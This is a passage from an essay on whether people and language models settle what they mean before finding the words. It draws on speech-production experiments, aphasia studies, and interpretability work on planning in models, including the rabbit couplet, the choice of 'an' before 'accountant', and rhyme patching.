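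So people do adopt views that a model suggested, often without noticing. This counts against treating a writer's "that is what I meant" as proof of what she had in mind before, regardless of who can be said to mean a text she wrote with a model. It is weaker evidence that she had nothing determinate in mind, since someone with a definite opinion about social media can be talked out of it, and a friend with a good argument may do the same. To tell whether a writer changed her mind or had no definite view to begin with, we would need to know what she thought before the first suggestion appeared, in more detail than an opinion survey gives.

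### What a change in understanding can show

Baaijen and Galbraith's ratings leave the same gap, because they do not record which thoughts a writer had before and after writing. If a student rates her knowledge of the topic at 4 before writing and 5 afterwards, she may have had a new idea while typing a sentence. She may also have had all the ideas beforehand and only later seen how they fit together, or have become more confident after filling two pages. Her rating could even fall because she realized while writing how little she knew.

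Baaijen and Galbraith defend the rating by citing earlier studies in which it rose with the number of new ideas that writers produced after writing, with a correlation of about 0.7 in some conditions. A count of new ideas is better evidence, because it at least concerns particular thoughts, but it can include only ideas that someone has put into words. If the man at the seminar had been asked to list his ideas before he found the sentence he wanted, he would have left out his objection. If he had then listed it afterwards, a researcher would have counted it as new, even if Alshanetsky is right that he had it all along.

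Showing writers several sentences before they begin and asking which one matches what they have in mind would probably not work either. The experiments with writing assistants suggest that some writers would adopt a sentence they had just read and believe it had been their own.

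## What experiments and brain recordings show about planning speech

Researchers who study writing rarely know what a writer had in mind before she began. Psychologists who study speech can partly avoid this problem by choosing what the speaker talks about. If they show her a drawing of bees stinging a man, they know roughly what she will say and exactly when she could first have known it. They can then measure when she looks at the bees, when she starts to speak and when she hesitates. But the drawing gives her most of her content, whereas the tenant had to find her own.

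### Levelt's model of speaking

The Dutch psychologist Willem Levelt set out the standard account in his book *Speaking* (1989). According to a summary in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, speaking starts with an intention to express something. Someone who wants to persuade a friend to see a film may decide to mention its reviews, its lead actor and that it is only on this week. She then turns one of these points, such as the short run, into a message, which is the content she prepares before choosing any words.

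The next stage is grammatical encoding, in which the speaker chooses words and puts them in order. The message about the bees contains only the bees, the man and who is stinging whom, without any word order, so she has to choose between "Bees are stinging a man" and "A man is being stung by bees", and between "man", "guy" and "victim". She then retrieves the sounds of the words and turns them into mouth movements. She also monitors herself by listening to what she has said and, on Levelt's account, by checking an inner version of the words before she says them.

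Levelt separated choosing a word from finding its sounds. The first step selects a lemma, a mental entry that records a word's meaning and grammar but not how it sounds. An Italian who cannot recall the word for "pen" usually still knows that it is feminine and takes "la", which she could not know from the idea of a pen alone. So the woman who could not remember "colander" may have had the lemma as well as the idea, and failed only to find the word's sounds.

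This is a prior-thought view, but Levelt assumed the prior thought without arguing for it. He wrote that "the mother of each speech act is a communicative intention", and elsewhere in the book that "where intentions come from is not a concern of this book". Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one’s own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, quote both remarks and complain that researchers have studied in detail how a message becomes speech while taking the message itself for granted. The complaint is fair, although Levelt could be right about how a message becomes speech wherever the message comes from.

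### Dennett's alternative

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He argued that if the message already specifies what the speaker is going to assert, most of the composing has happened before Levelt's model begins. He compared the part of the model that produces messages to "a homunculus with too much knowledge and responsibility". A homunculus is a little person inside the head who does our thinking.

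Dennett proposed instead that many specialised processes in the brain produce candidate words and phrases at the same time. None of them could compose a sentence alone. The candidates compete for a few thousandths of a second, usually without the speaker noticing, and the winner determines what she says. Before this competition, she has only what Dennett calls a mind-set, which favours some candidates and rules out others. On this view, speakers often learn exactly what they are saying as they say it.

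Suppose the tenant had phoned the agent instead of writing. Her annoyance would have made phrases such as "six days", "nobody's answered" and "the rent I pay" more likely to come to mind. If she happened to begin with "This is the third time I've", the words about being ignored would have been the easiest to add, so her complaint would have been about the agent's silence. In Levelt's model the message determines the words, but in Dennett's the words that come to mind can also help determine the message. This gives the formation view a mechanism that does not depend on Merleau-Ponty's descriptions of experience.

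The psychologist Bernard Baars suggested an intermediate view, in which the speaker settles on an approximate plan and several more detailed versions then compete, perhaps differing only slightly in meaning. A defender of the prior-thought view might accept this account of the tenant's case if every version was a complaint about silence.

Most of the experiments test how far ahead people plan, which is slightly different from testing whether content comes before words. A follower of Levelt can accept that speakers prepare a sentence in small pieces, as long as the content of each piece comes before its words. To support Dennett, an experiment would have to show that the choice of words affected the content.

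### What slips of the tongue show

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that each word in a sentence triggered the next. Ferreira (1993) credits Karl Lashley with changing their minds in 1951, when he argued that people perform complicated sequences of movements too fast to plan them one element at a time. Slips of the tongue support his argument. Someone who says "breakfast is the Wheaties of champions" had the word "breakfast" ready well before its turn, and someone who says "fleaky squoor" for "squeaky floor" had the sounds of both words ready at once.

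Speakers make slips of the tongue only about once in a thousand words, but the slips follow a pattern. People say "couch" for "chair", which is close in meaning, or "bear" for "chair", which is close in sound. This is the main evidence that choosing a word and finding its sounds are separate steps. The steps may be less tidy than the pattern suggests, however. When researchers recorded speakers' muscles during slips, they often found movements towards the intended sound and the wrong one at the same time, so the two sounds seem to compete rather than one simply replacing the other.

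A slip of the tongue shows that a later word was ready early, but not how the speaker thought of it. "The breakfast of champions" is an advertising slogan, so anyone who garbles it is recalling a phrase they have known for years, which Merleau-Ponty would call "spoken speech."

Speakers hesitate about once every twenty words in spontaneous talk, much more often than they make slips. These hesitations suggest that speakers often begin without a complete plan. In one study, people talked freely and a second group read the same sentences aloud. The talkers paused before certain kinds of clause, but the readers did not. Both groups said the same words, so the talkers were probably pausing to work out what came next.

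### Looking at the bees before naming them

Konopka (2018) traces modern research on planning speech to two nineteenth-century German scholars, who argued about it for almost forty years. Hermann Paul thought speakers could build a sentence roughly one idea and one word at a time. Wilhelm Wundt thought they first had to grasp the whole event, including who did what to whom.

In *What the Eyes Say about Speaking*, Griffin and Bock (2000) tracked people's eyes as they described drawings of simple events. At first the speakers' eyes moved much like those of people who only had to understand the event, so the speakers seemed to take in what was happening before they chose what to mention first. After that, they looked at each thing less than a second before naming it. Their eyes followed the order of the sentence, whether it was active or passive, even when the researchers flipped the drawing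 or swapped the characters' roles.

People can take in an event very quickly. In a later experiment, Bock and colleagues showed people a clock for either a tenth of a second or three seconds and asked them to say the time. Those who had only a glimpse made few extra mistakes. Finding the words takes longer. People need less than 150 milliseconds to recognise a familiar object in a drawing, but often more than 900 milliseconds to start saying its name.

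Speakers also seem to plan meaning further ahead than sound. Antje Meyer asked Dutch speakers to name two pictured objects in a phrase such as "the arrow and the bag" while they heard a distracting word. A word related in meaning to either object changed how soon they began to speak, but a word related in sound did so only when it resembled the first name. So before they said "arrow", they had probably selected the word "bag" but not yet prepared its sounds.

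These results favour Wundt on the content of simple sentences and Paul on the wording. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) point out that people can take in a simple picture within a few hundred milliseconds, so speakers in such studies may have had the whole message in mind before they spoke and worked out only the wording piece by piece. Evidence that people prepare words at the last moment therefore does not show that they were still working out what to say.

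### A timeline of one sentence

The table combines these findings for a speaker who sees the drawing and says "A man is stung by bees." The times are approximate and come from several studies.

| When | What the speaker is doing | What is probably settled |
|---|---|---|
| The first few tenths of a second | Taking in the drawing | That bees are stinging a man |
| About a second before she speaks | Looking at the man | That he comes first, then the word "man" and its sounds |
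| While she says "A man is stung by" | Looking at the bees | The word "bees" and its sounds |
| As she hears the sentence | Listening for mistakes | Whether to correct anything |

Griffin (1998), in *What the Eye Says About Sentence Planning*, also found that speakers prepared the subject noun before speaking and the object noun while speaking. Researchers still disagree about when a speaker chooses the verb. According to OECS, they agree only that a fluent speaker has selected the first content word and its first sound before she starts.

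After saying "A man", the speaker can no longer say "Bees are stinging a man", but she can still report the same event. For this sentence, then, the content came first and stayed the same while the wording developed. That is unsurprising because the drawing supplied the content, so it is weak evidence about a sentence like the tenant's, for which there was no drawing.

### Starting a sentence before working out the answer

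Mental arithmetic lets researchers study how people speak when they have to work out what to say. French speakers say the equivalent of "twenty-five", while Dutch speakers say "five and twenty". Marc Brysbaert and colleagues asked both groups to add numbers aloud. The French speakers started 56 milliseconds sooner on 21 + 4 than on 4 + 21, while the Dutch speakers started 51 milliseconds sooner on 4 + 21 than on 21 + 4. The difference between the groups disappeared when they typed their answers. The researchers concluded that people started speaking once they had the first part of the number, then worked out the rest while talking.

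Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, used harder sums, such as 21 + 66. Their first experiment had three groups of 32 students. The first group gave only the answer, the second said "Eighty-seven is the answer" and the third said "The answer is eighty-seven." The third group could have started talking at once and done the sum while saying "the answer is", but they did not. All three groups waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking when the sum needed no carrying, and harder sums delayed all three equally.

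The second experiment put 50 other students under time pressure. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if they had not spoken in time. Everyone had to use the form "The answer is eighty-seven." The students began speaking after about 0.63 seconds on the same kind of sum, and 96% of their answers were still correct. They did some of the adding while they talked. The words "the answer is" took them about 0.75 seconds, compared with about 0.46 in the first experiment, and took longer when the sum was hard.

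Even under pressure, speakers began 26 milliseconds later when the units were hard to add. The units came at the end of the sentence, so they must have started on the whole sum before they spoke. Ferreira and Swets concluded that people partly control how far ahead they plan. Linda Wheeldon and Aditi Lahiri had found something similar in Dutch. Speakers who had to answer quickly began when the first word was ready, but when they had to prepare carefully, the complexity of the whole sentence affected how long they waited.

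The hurried students began speaking with the definite purpose of stating the sum, but before they had worked it out. This is good evidence against any version of the prior-thought view that requires the whole message to be complete before the first word. It is weaker evidence for the formation view, because the students settled the content by calculating while they talked, and 21 + 66 is 87 whatever words they use.

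### Noticing something too late

Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus (2006), in *Watching the eyes when talking about size*, studied speakers whose message changed while they were planning or saying a phrase. They recruited 18 pairs of friends, who sat at separate screens showing the same 12 pictures in different positions. The computer highlighted a target picture on the speaker's screen, and the speaker had to tell the other person to click on it. On a quarter of the trials, another picture differed from the target only in size. If the target was a small triangle and there was also a large one, "the triangle" would not tell the listener which to click.

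Speakers who looked at the second triangle nearly always mentioned size, but how they did so depended on when they first looked.

| What the speaker said | Average time of the first look at the other picture |
|---|---|
| "the small triangle" | 605 milliseconds before speaking |
| "the triangle, uh small one" | 88 milliseconds after starting to speak |
| "the square with small triangles" | 34 milliseconds before speaking |
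| "the square with triangles, uh small ones" | 901 milliseconds after starting to speak |

In the second case, speakers prepared "the triangle" and began to say it before discovering that it was not enough. They started about half a second sooner than those who said "the small triangle", presumably because they had not spent time preparing "small". In the third case, most speakers can hardly have planned the word "small" before they said "the square", because on average they had only just noticed that size mattered. Yet they spoke fluently, and a listener would have assumed that they had the whole phrase in mind from the start. A fluent sentence therefore does not show that its content was complete when the speaker began.

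The researchers did not control when speakers looked, so other differences between the trials may have contributed. Speakers also used size words on 27% of the trials where no other picture made them necessary, perhaps out of habit. Neither problem seems serious enough to explain why the timing of the look matched the form of the phrase so closely.

This is better evidence that people can add to a message halfway through a phrase than the arithmetic results are. But the new content came from something the speakers saw, whereas the formation view, at least as Dennett would explain it, requires the words themselves to affect the content. Saying "the triangle" may have made some speakers check for another one, in which case their wording did affect what they said next. The experiment cannot show whether this happened.

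### Hearing oneself say a different word

Lind and colleagues wanted to know whether speakers learn what they mean partly by listening to themselves. According to what they call comparator models, such as Levelt's, a speaker compares what she hears with what she intended, so she should notice if someone secretly replaced her word with another. According to inferential models, such as Dennett's, she works out what she has said from the available evidence, including the sound of her own voice, and might accept the replacement as her own.

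Experimenters tested 78 Swedish speakers on a task in which people see the name of one colour written in another and have to say the colour of the letters. If the word "grey" appeared in green, the correct answer was "green". The participants wore headsets that blocked most of the sound of their own voices and played their speech back to them through a microphone and earphones. During the task, the experimenters recorded each participant saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). Later, when the participant said "grön", the computer sometimes played the recording of "grå" instead, or the other way round. It made each of these replacements twice in 250 trials, and after each one the screen displayed the question "What did you say?"

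When the recording began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the participant's own word, only 32% of the replacements were detected, and participants were sure of what had happened in at most 4% of cases. When the timing was worse, they detected 55.5%. The researchers then examined the replacements that nobody had noticed:

- In 38.5% of cases, the participant answered with the word they had heard.
- In 16.5%, they accepted the word as theirs but corrected it, for example by saying "no, green".
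- In 29.7%, they gave the word they had really said, but explained afterwards that they thought they had made a mistake.

In 85% of these cases, therefore, people believed they had said a word they had not said. When no word was replaced, they answered the question accurately 99.4% of the time. Lind and colleagues concluded that we often don't fully specify what we mean before we speak, and that we listen to ourselves to help specify it.

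Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying*, replied that the results do not show that speakers always use the sound of their voices in this way. They added that we hear our own voices mainly through the bones of the head, which is why recordings of ourselves sound strange. Lind and colleagues had filtered the recordings to allow for some of the difference, but their critics did not think this was enough. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, answered that the critics had ignored the importance of timing. That is a reasonable defence of the detection rates, since poorly timed replacements were much easier to notice, but it does not settle what the participants' mistakes show about their intentions.

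The participants' corrections suggest that their intention was definite all along. Someone who sees green letters, says "green", hears "gray" and protests "no, green" knows what she meant to say and is wrong only about whether she said it. Participants who thought they had made a mistake must also have had a correct answer in mind to judge it against. Even those who reported the word they had heard may have known it was wrong, because the on-screen question was about what they had said, not what they had meant.

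The experiment shows that people rely on hearing themselves to know which words they have said, and that they can sincerely claim a word someone else chose as their own. Like the experiments with writing assistants, it gives us reason to distrust a writer who recognises a sentence as exactly what she had in mind. But the task required people to name a colour they could see, so what they meant to say was as fixed as it was with the drawing of the bees. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the result applies to ordinary conversation, where a speaker might be less certain of what she meant and more willing to accept a substitute.

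### Recording the brain before speech and typing

Brain recordings can show whether information about a word is present before someone says it. Researchers have long known that the parts of the brain that process sound respond less when a person speaks than when she hears a recording of her own voice. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sounds it is about to produce. Lind and colleagues accept that a speaker therefore knows something about her words in advance that a listener doesn't, but argue that she may know only how they will sound, not what they will mean.

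More recent studies record single cells. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024), researchers inserted very fine probes into the brains of people having planned surgery. They found cells in the prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, whose activity reflected the sounds of a word and their order before the person said it. From these cells they could predict the coming word's syllables and its meaningful parts, such as the "s" in "bees".

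*Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (2026) reports recordings from two people with brain implants designed to restore speech. As they prepared to say a made-up sequence of sounds, activity in an area that prepares movements represented several upcoming sounds at once, up to a whole word. When they had more than one word to say, the activity mostly represented the first. This fits Meyer's finding that speakers had prepared the sounds of "arrow" but not yet those of "bag".

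In *From Thought to Action*, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) studied a longer chain of planning by recording magnetic and electrical brain signals from outside the heads of 35 skilled typists as they typed sentences. Before each word, information about its context appeared in the signals first, followed by information about the word itself, its syllables and finally its letters. Each kind lasted for some time, so several were present at once.

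Levelt would predict roughly this order, and it extends to typing. Someone who holds the formation view could also expect it, because the typists were reproducing sentences they had just read and didn't need to decide what to say. In both of the other studies, researchers read information from the brain about how a word sounds or is put together, which a speaker could have ready without having settled what the rest of her sentence would claim.

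To study the tenant's question, researchers would have to record people who were still working out what they thought, and find brain activity that predicted the particular claim each person went on to make, not just its topic or mood. Even that would show only that the information was there, unless changing the activity also changed the claim. Researchers can rarely make such a change in a human brain, but they can try a comparable test on language models, whose activations they can alter directly.

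### Reasoning after losing language

People with severe aphasia provide the best evidence that some thinking does not need language. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar, but they could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They could also solve problems with brackets, where the order of the steps matters much as structure does in a sentence. Varley had earlier described a man with similar damage who could still reason about causes and work out what false belief another person would hold.

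Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson generalize from such cases in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024). They also cite brain scans in which the areas that respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences respond little when the same people do sums or solve logic problems. They point to people with good language but impaired reasoning, which suggests that language is not enough for thinking well. Finally, they argue that languages have features that make communication efficient. For example, common words tend to be short, which saves speakers effort but has no obvious value for a person thinking silently.

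Together, these findings make a strong case against the idea that thinking is silent speech. They also count against Merleau-Ponty's claim that language and thought express a single capacity, since Varley's patients should then have lost their arithmetic along with their grammar. Merleau-Ponty could reply that these men had learned arithmetic through language before their injuries, and were using thoughts that words had already helped to form. That could explain how they acquired the ability, but not how they could solve a new problem without putting the steps into words.

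The prior-thought view also has to show that people usually have a sentence's particular content in mind before they say or write it. Aphasia studies do not show this, because they test whether people can solve problems that have a right answer, and the problem itself determines most of what they need to think. Working out a sum with brackets is different from complaining to a letting agent when you are annoyed for several reasons and have not decided which to raise.

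The brain scans have the same limitation. They show that the language areas are not much involved in solving a logic puzzle, but a person composing an email is using those areas. Activity there could affect which thought she ends up with, even if she had many other thoughts that day without using them.

Most adults can add 21 and 66 silently. The students racing against the shrinking bar could too, yet they said "The answer is" before they had finished adding. Someone who can complete a thought without words has not necessarily completed it before she speaks. The tenant may have been able to realise, with no sentence in her head, that the agent's silence was what bothered her, and still not have realised it until she was typing her third draft.

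## What has been found inside language models about words not yet written

Since 2025 several groups have altered language models' activations partway through a text to see whether the later words change. They have mostly used rhyming couplets, where a rhyming word has to come at a known place several words ahead. One commercial model sometimes represents a later word before reaching it and chooses the words in between to lead up to it. The groups disagree about how common this is in the smaller models that anyone can download, and the strictest tests of these models have mostly found plans that reach only a few words ahead.

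### What carries over from one token to the next

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain how a model carries information forward as it writes. Some layers process each token's position separately, while attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. At the end of a line of verse, the model computes activations for that position, which remain available while it produces every later token. If these activations represent the word "rabbit", they can influence each word of the next line.

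The activations at a position depend only on the model's parameters and the text up to that point. The same first line therefore gives the same activations at the line break, even if sampling then produces different second lines. A plan at the line break may favour one ending strongly or several about equally.

It is less clear whether training encourages a model to look ahead. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking into the Future* that training does this poorly, because it rewards the model only for the next token and forces the model to commit to a word at every step. They trained a model to run several steps ahead internally before it output anything, which raised its accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%. But predicting the next token well can require looking further ahead. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Can Take False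 First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that the probability of a token is the combined probability of all the continuations that begin with it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the chance of "an" depends on whether "accountant" or "bookkeeper" is coming. A perfect predictor would have to reflect this, though it would not have to represent each continuation separately.

### What counts as evidence of a plan

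The weakest test is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a later word from the model's activations at an earlier position. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain some information about that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the future output of a model that only ever counted 0, 2, 4, 6, but such a model would not need to plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

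By 2024, researchers were arguing about why models contain information about later words. A model might compute it for later use, or it might be a by-product of predicting the next token. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the later word also helps predict the next one, as "accountant" helps predict "an". Hanna and Ameisen therefore ask what the information does.

A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the later word changes too. Researchers can push the activations in a chosen direction (steering) or replace them with activations from another text (patching). If suppressing a representation of "rabbit" stops the model from writing "rabbit" several words later, the representation was one of the causes of that word. Hanna and Ameisen call this forward planning.

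The strongest test of planning is whether a model's representation of a later word affects the words the model writes first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it has not used "Austin" to choose that word. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "backward planning" for choosing earlier words to lead to a later one. Their definition of latent planning requires an internal representation to cause the model to write both the later word and a context that suits it.

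Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned a similar idea into a definition that software can mostly check. It uses features, which are patterns that a separate program picks out of the activations and which often correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme. Call the next token *yₙ* and some later token *yₘ*. A model is planning for *yₘ* if a feature at an earlier position meets two conditions:

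1. **Future-token encoding.** When researchers convert the feature's direction in the activations into scores for the whole vocabulary, *yₘ* is among the *K* highest.
2. **Precursor influence.** When they subtract some multiple *α* of that direction at that position and let the model continue, the next token *yₙ* changes, at least one token between *yₙ* and *yₘ* changes, and *yₘ* no longer appears.

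Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature favours *yₘ* but affects the text only just before *yₘ* is due. They classify a case as "can't say" if *yₘ* was already in the prompt or the change turned the output into nonsense.

A model could meet their second condition without backward planning, because the condition requires the words in between to change but doesn't require the original words to have prepared for *yₘ*. Removing a feature could disrupt a sentence in many ways unrelated to a plan.

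### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which of them had contributed to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that fit both the rhyme and the sense only when it reached the end of the line.

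The copy is imperfect, so they checked this by intervening in the real model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", which made the line much more likely to end in "green". The change had an effect only at the line break.

Next the researchers traced what led the model to write "like", which comes several words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the line break strengthened features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit", with no comparison. This is backward planning, because the planned ending influenced a word that came before it.

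Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the next line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the model had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the path of a lone white rabbit.

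The 70% is a success rate for changing the last word, and it includes some lines that barely lead up to that word, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a poem about a bot named Claude. It also doesn't measure how often the model plans when no one intervenes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that their tools missed some plans. They say that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from those successes. The couplet is good evidence that a language model can plan a line, but it doesn't show that the model usually does.

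The experiment supports each of the two views of writing only in part. Something definite existed before the line and shaped it, as the prior-thought view would predict. But it was a word, and the model had no message about rabbits to convey. The man's hunger is like a rabbit's because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", so the wording determined the content. Dennett proposed this order of events for human speech, but the experiments on speakers could not demonstrate it. Two words were also active at the line break, so the choice between comparing the man to an animal and criticising his habits may still have been open at that point.

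### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the shortest plan a model could make. They gave it an example and then an unfinished sentence: "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", it must first write "an". They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, whose internal workings researchers can examine.

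In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is". They strengthen features that favour "an", and the model outputs "an".

All five models did well when the correct article was "a", which is more common in English and was correct for about three-quarters of the descriptions. The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" improved steadily with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of those cases right.

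To test whether the features mattered, Hanna and Ameisen switched them off where a model had correctly written "an", and its performance fell. Where a model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features' strength by five, and performance rose sharply. Strengthening the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models had the beginnings of the same mechanism but often failed to use it. Strengthening random features did not help. Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, probably because a model that usually writes "a" anyway does not need a plan for it.

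Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. First, the "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly. When they strengthened these features but held all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker and hurt performance as often as it helped, so most of the effect must pass through the features for "an". Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. They tested this with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which a model should continue with "is 1". They found similar planning there, although "is 1 dog left" is not plausibly one word. Some smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer in time to choose the verb.

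This is convincing evidence of latent planning, though only for the word after next. The evidence was weaker in Spanish. When the same models had to choose between "el" and "la", none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks that are common in training, rather than learning to plan in general.

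### Whether smaller models plan their rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme, but it seems to have done so mostly without planning the second line. When it began that line, it showed little sign of where the line would end. Towards the end, features that mark an approaching line ending became active, and the model drew the rhyming sound from the end of the first line in time to choose the last word.

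They still found some forward planning. When they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The earlier words in the second line changed too. To test whether the new words led towards the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each line while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced a suitable word about equally often for both lines, so the altered words had not prepared for the new rhyme any better than the original ones. A change in the earlier words is therefore not enough to show that the model chose them to lead to the rhyme.

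The larger models showed some exceptions. A feature for "night" sometimes became active before the model wrote "in the night", and adding such features to children's stories led it to produce whole phrases that suited the word. But these features occurred in only a small minority of the couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

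Nainani and colleagues reached a similar result with the rabbit couplet itself. They gave the first line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both of their conditions, and the features that favoured "habit" mattered only at the last word.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, disagree. They tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they took its average activations at the end of lines rhyming with, say, "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added the difference to its activations at the end of a new first line. Except in the weakest models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. The middle of the line often changed as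 well. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Their evidence for backward planning comes from a test like Hanna and Ameisen's. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. The second line may have been written to lead to that rhyme, but its subject could also explain the result. A first line that ends in "night" may well lead to a second line about darkness, which may well end in "light" even if nobody asked for a rhyme. So the test does not show that the models planned, although it would be surprising if subject matter explained the whole effect in every model.

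### A rhyme that is readable but not in use

The position at which researchers steer the model also matters. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model processes as the end of that line. The model could then refer back to the altered word when it produces the rhyme, without having planned ahead. The line break is a better place to test because it contains no rhyming word, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere.

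In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They call a representation planning-compatible if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it unusually well, and they call a position a causally active planning site if replacing the activations there changes the rhyme. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe at the line break predicted the rhyming word much better than a probe a few tokens later. In ordinary prose, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did little better than guessing from how common each word is.

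Ma and Rui then ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", and patched the first run by copying in activations from the second. After patching, one model followed the "fright" line with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the substituted word when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

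| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B carried information about the rhyme in their activations at the line break, but they did not use it and relied throughout on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply accumulate information from the word before it. This is the clearest evidence that finding a future word in a model's activations is different from finding a plan.

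Gemma-3-27B did use the line break. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the last word, but around layer 30 of 62 the influence moved to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that copy information between positions. The result is based on only five pairs of prompts, and the effect varied a good deal between them. A successful patch changes the rhyme but not necessarily a particular word, so the model may have stored only the requirement to rhyme with "fear" and not a specific ending. Ma and Rui did not test whether the words in between led up to the rhyme.

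A smaller replication shows how easily researchers can mistake improvisation for planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, added a feature for "around" at each position in a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the probability of "around" from about one in twenty million to 46%, but only at the final position. He first presented this as a replication of Anthropic's finding, but in a July 2026 correction he reported that the same change at the line break has no effect in either of the two models he tested. Nainani and colleagues use the term "improvisation" for cases like this, where a change works only when the word is due.

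Jacopin also tried steering with average differences, as Maar and colleagues did, but this changed the rhyme less than 0.5% of the time. Maar and colleagues had succeeded with models as small as his, so when a study finds no planning, the method may sometimes be at fault. On balance, though, the stricter tests support Hanna and Ameisen's view that open models seldom plan a whole line. Size alone does not explain which models plan, since Gemma-3-27B used the line break and a Llama model more than twice as large did not.

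### How far ahead models look

How far ahead a model plans also depends on what it is writing. Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on short programming problems, including one that required sorting pairs of values by the second value. The correct instruction ends by referring to that second value, which the programming language numbers 1. A feature for "1" was active about eight tokens before the model wrote it, and it caused the model to write a comma and continue the instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program no longer worked. But the model improvised other parts of its programs, sometimes switching between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

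They also compared this model with an earlier version that had not been trained to follow instructions. The earlier version did just as well when improvisation was enough, but worse when the task needed planning. The instruction training seems to have improved an ability the model already had.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure this planning horizon more generally. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They compressed a model's activations into a small set of codes, then measured how much the codes for a prompt revealed about the model's state as it produced each later token.

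In sentences generated from an artificial grammar, where most choices depend on nearby tokens, this information had dropped to about a fifth of its initial level by the tenth token. But when the model was given a list of links between numbered points and had to find a route through the network, the prompt's activations stayed informative about later steps. On short routes, they contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they would if the model were working backwards from the goal.

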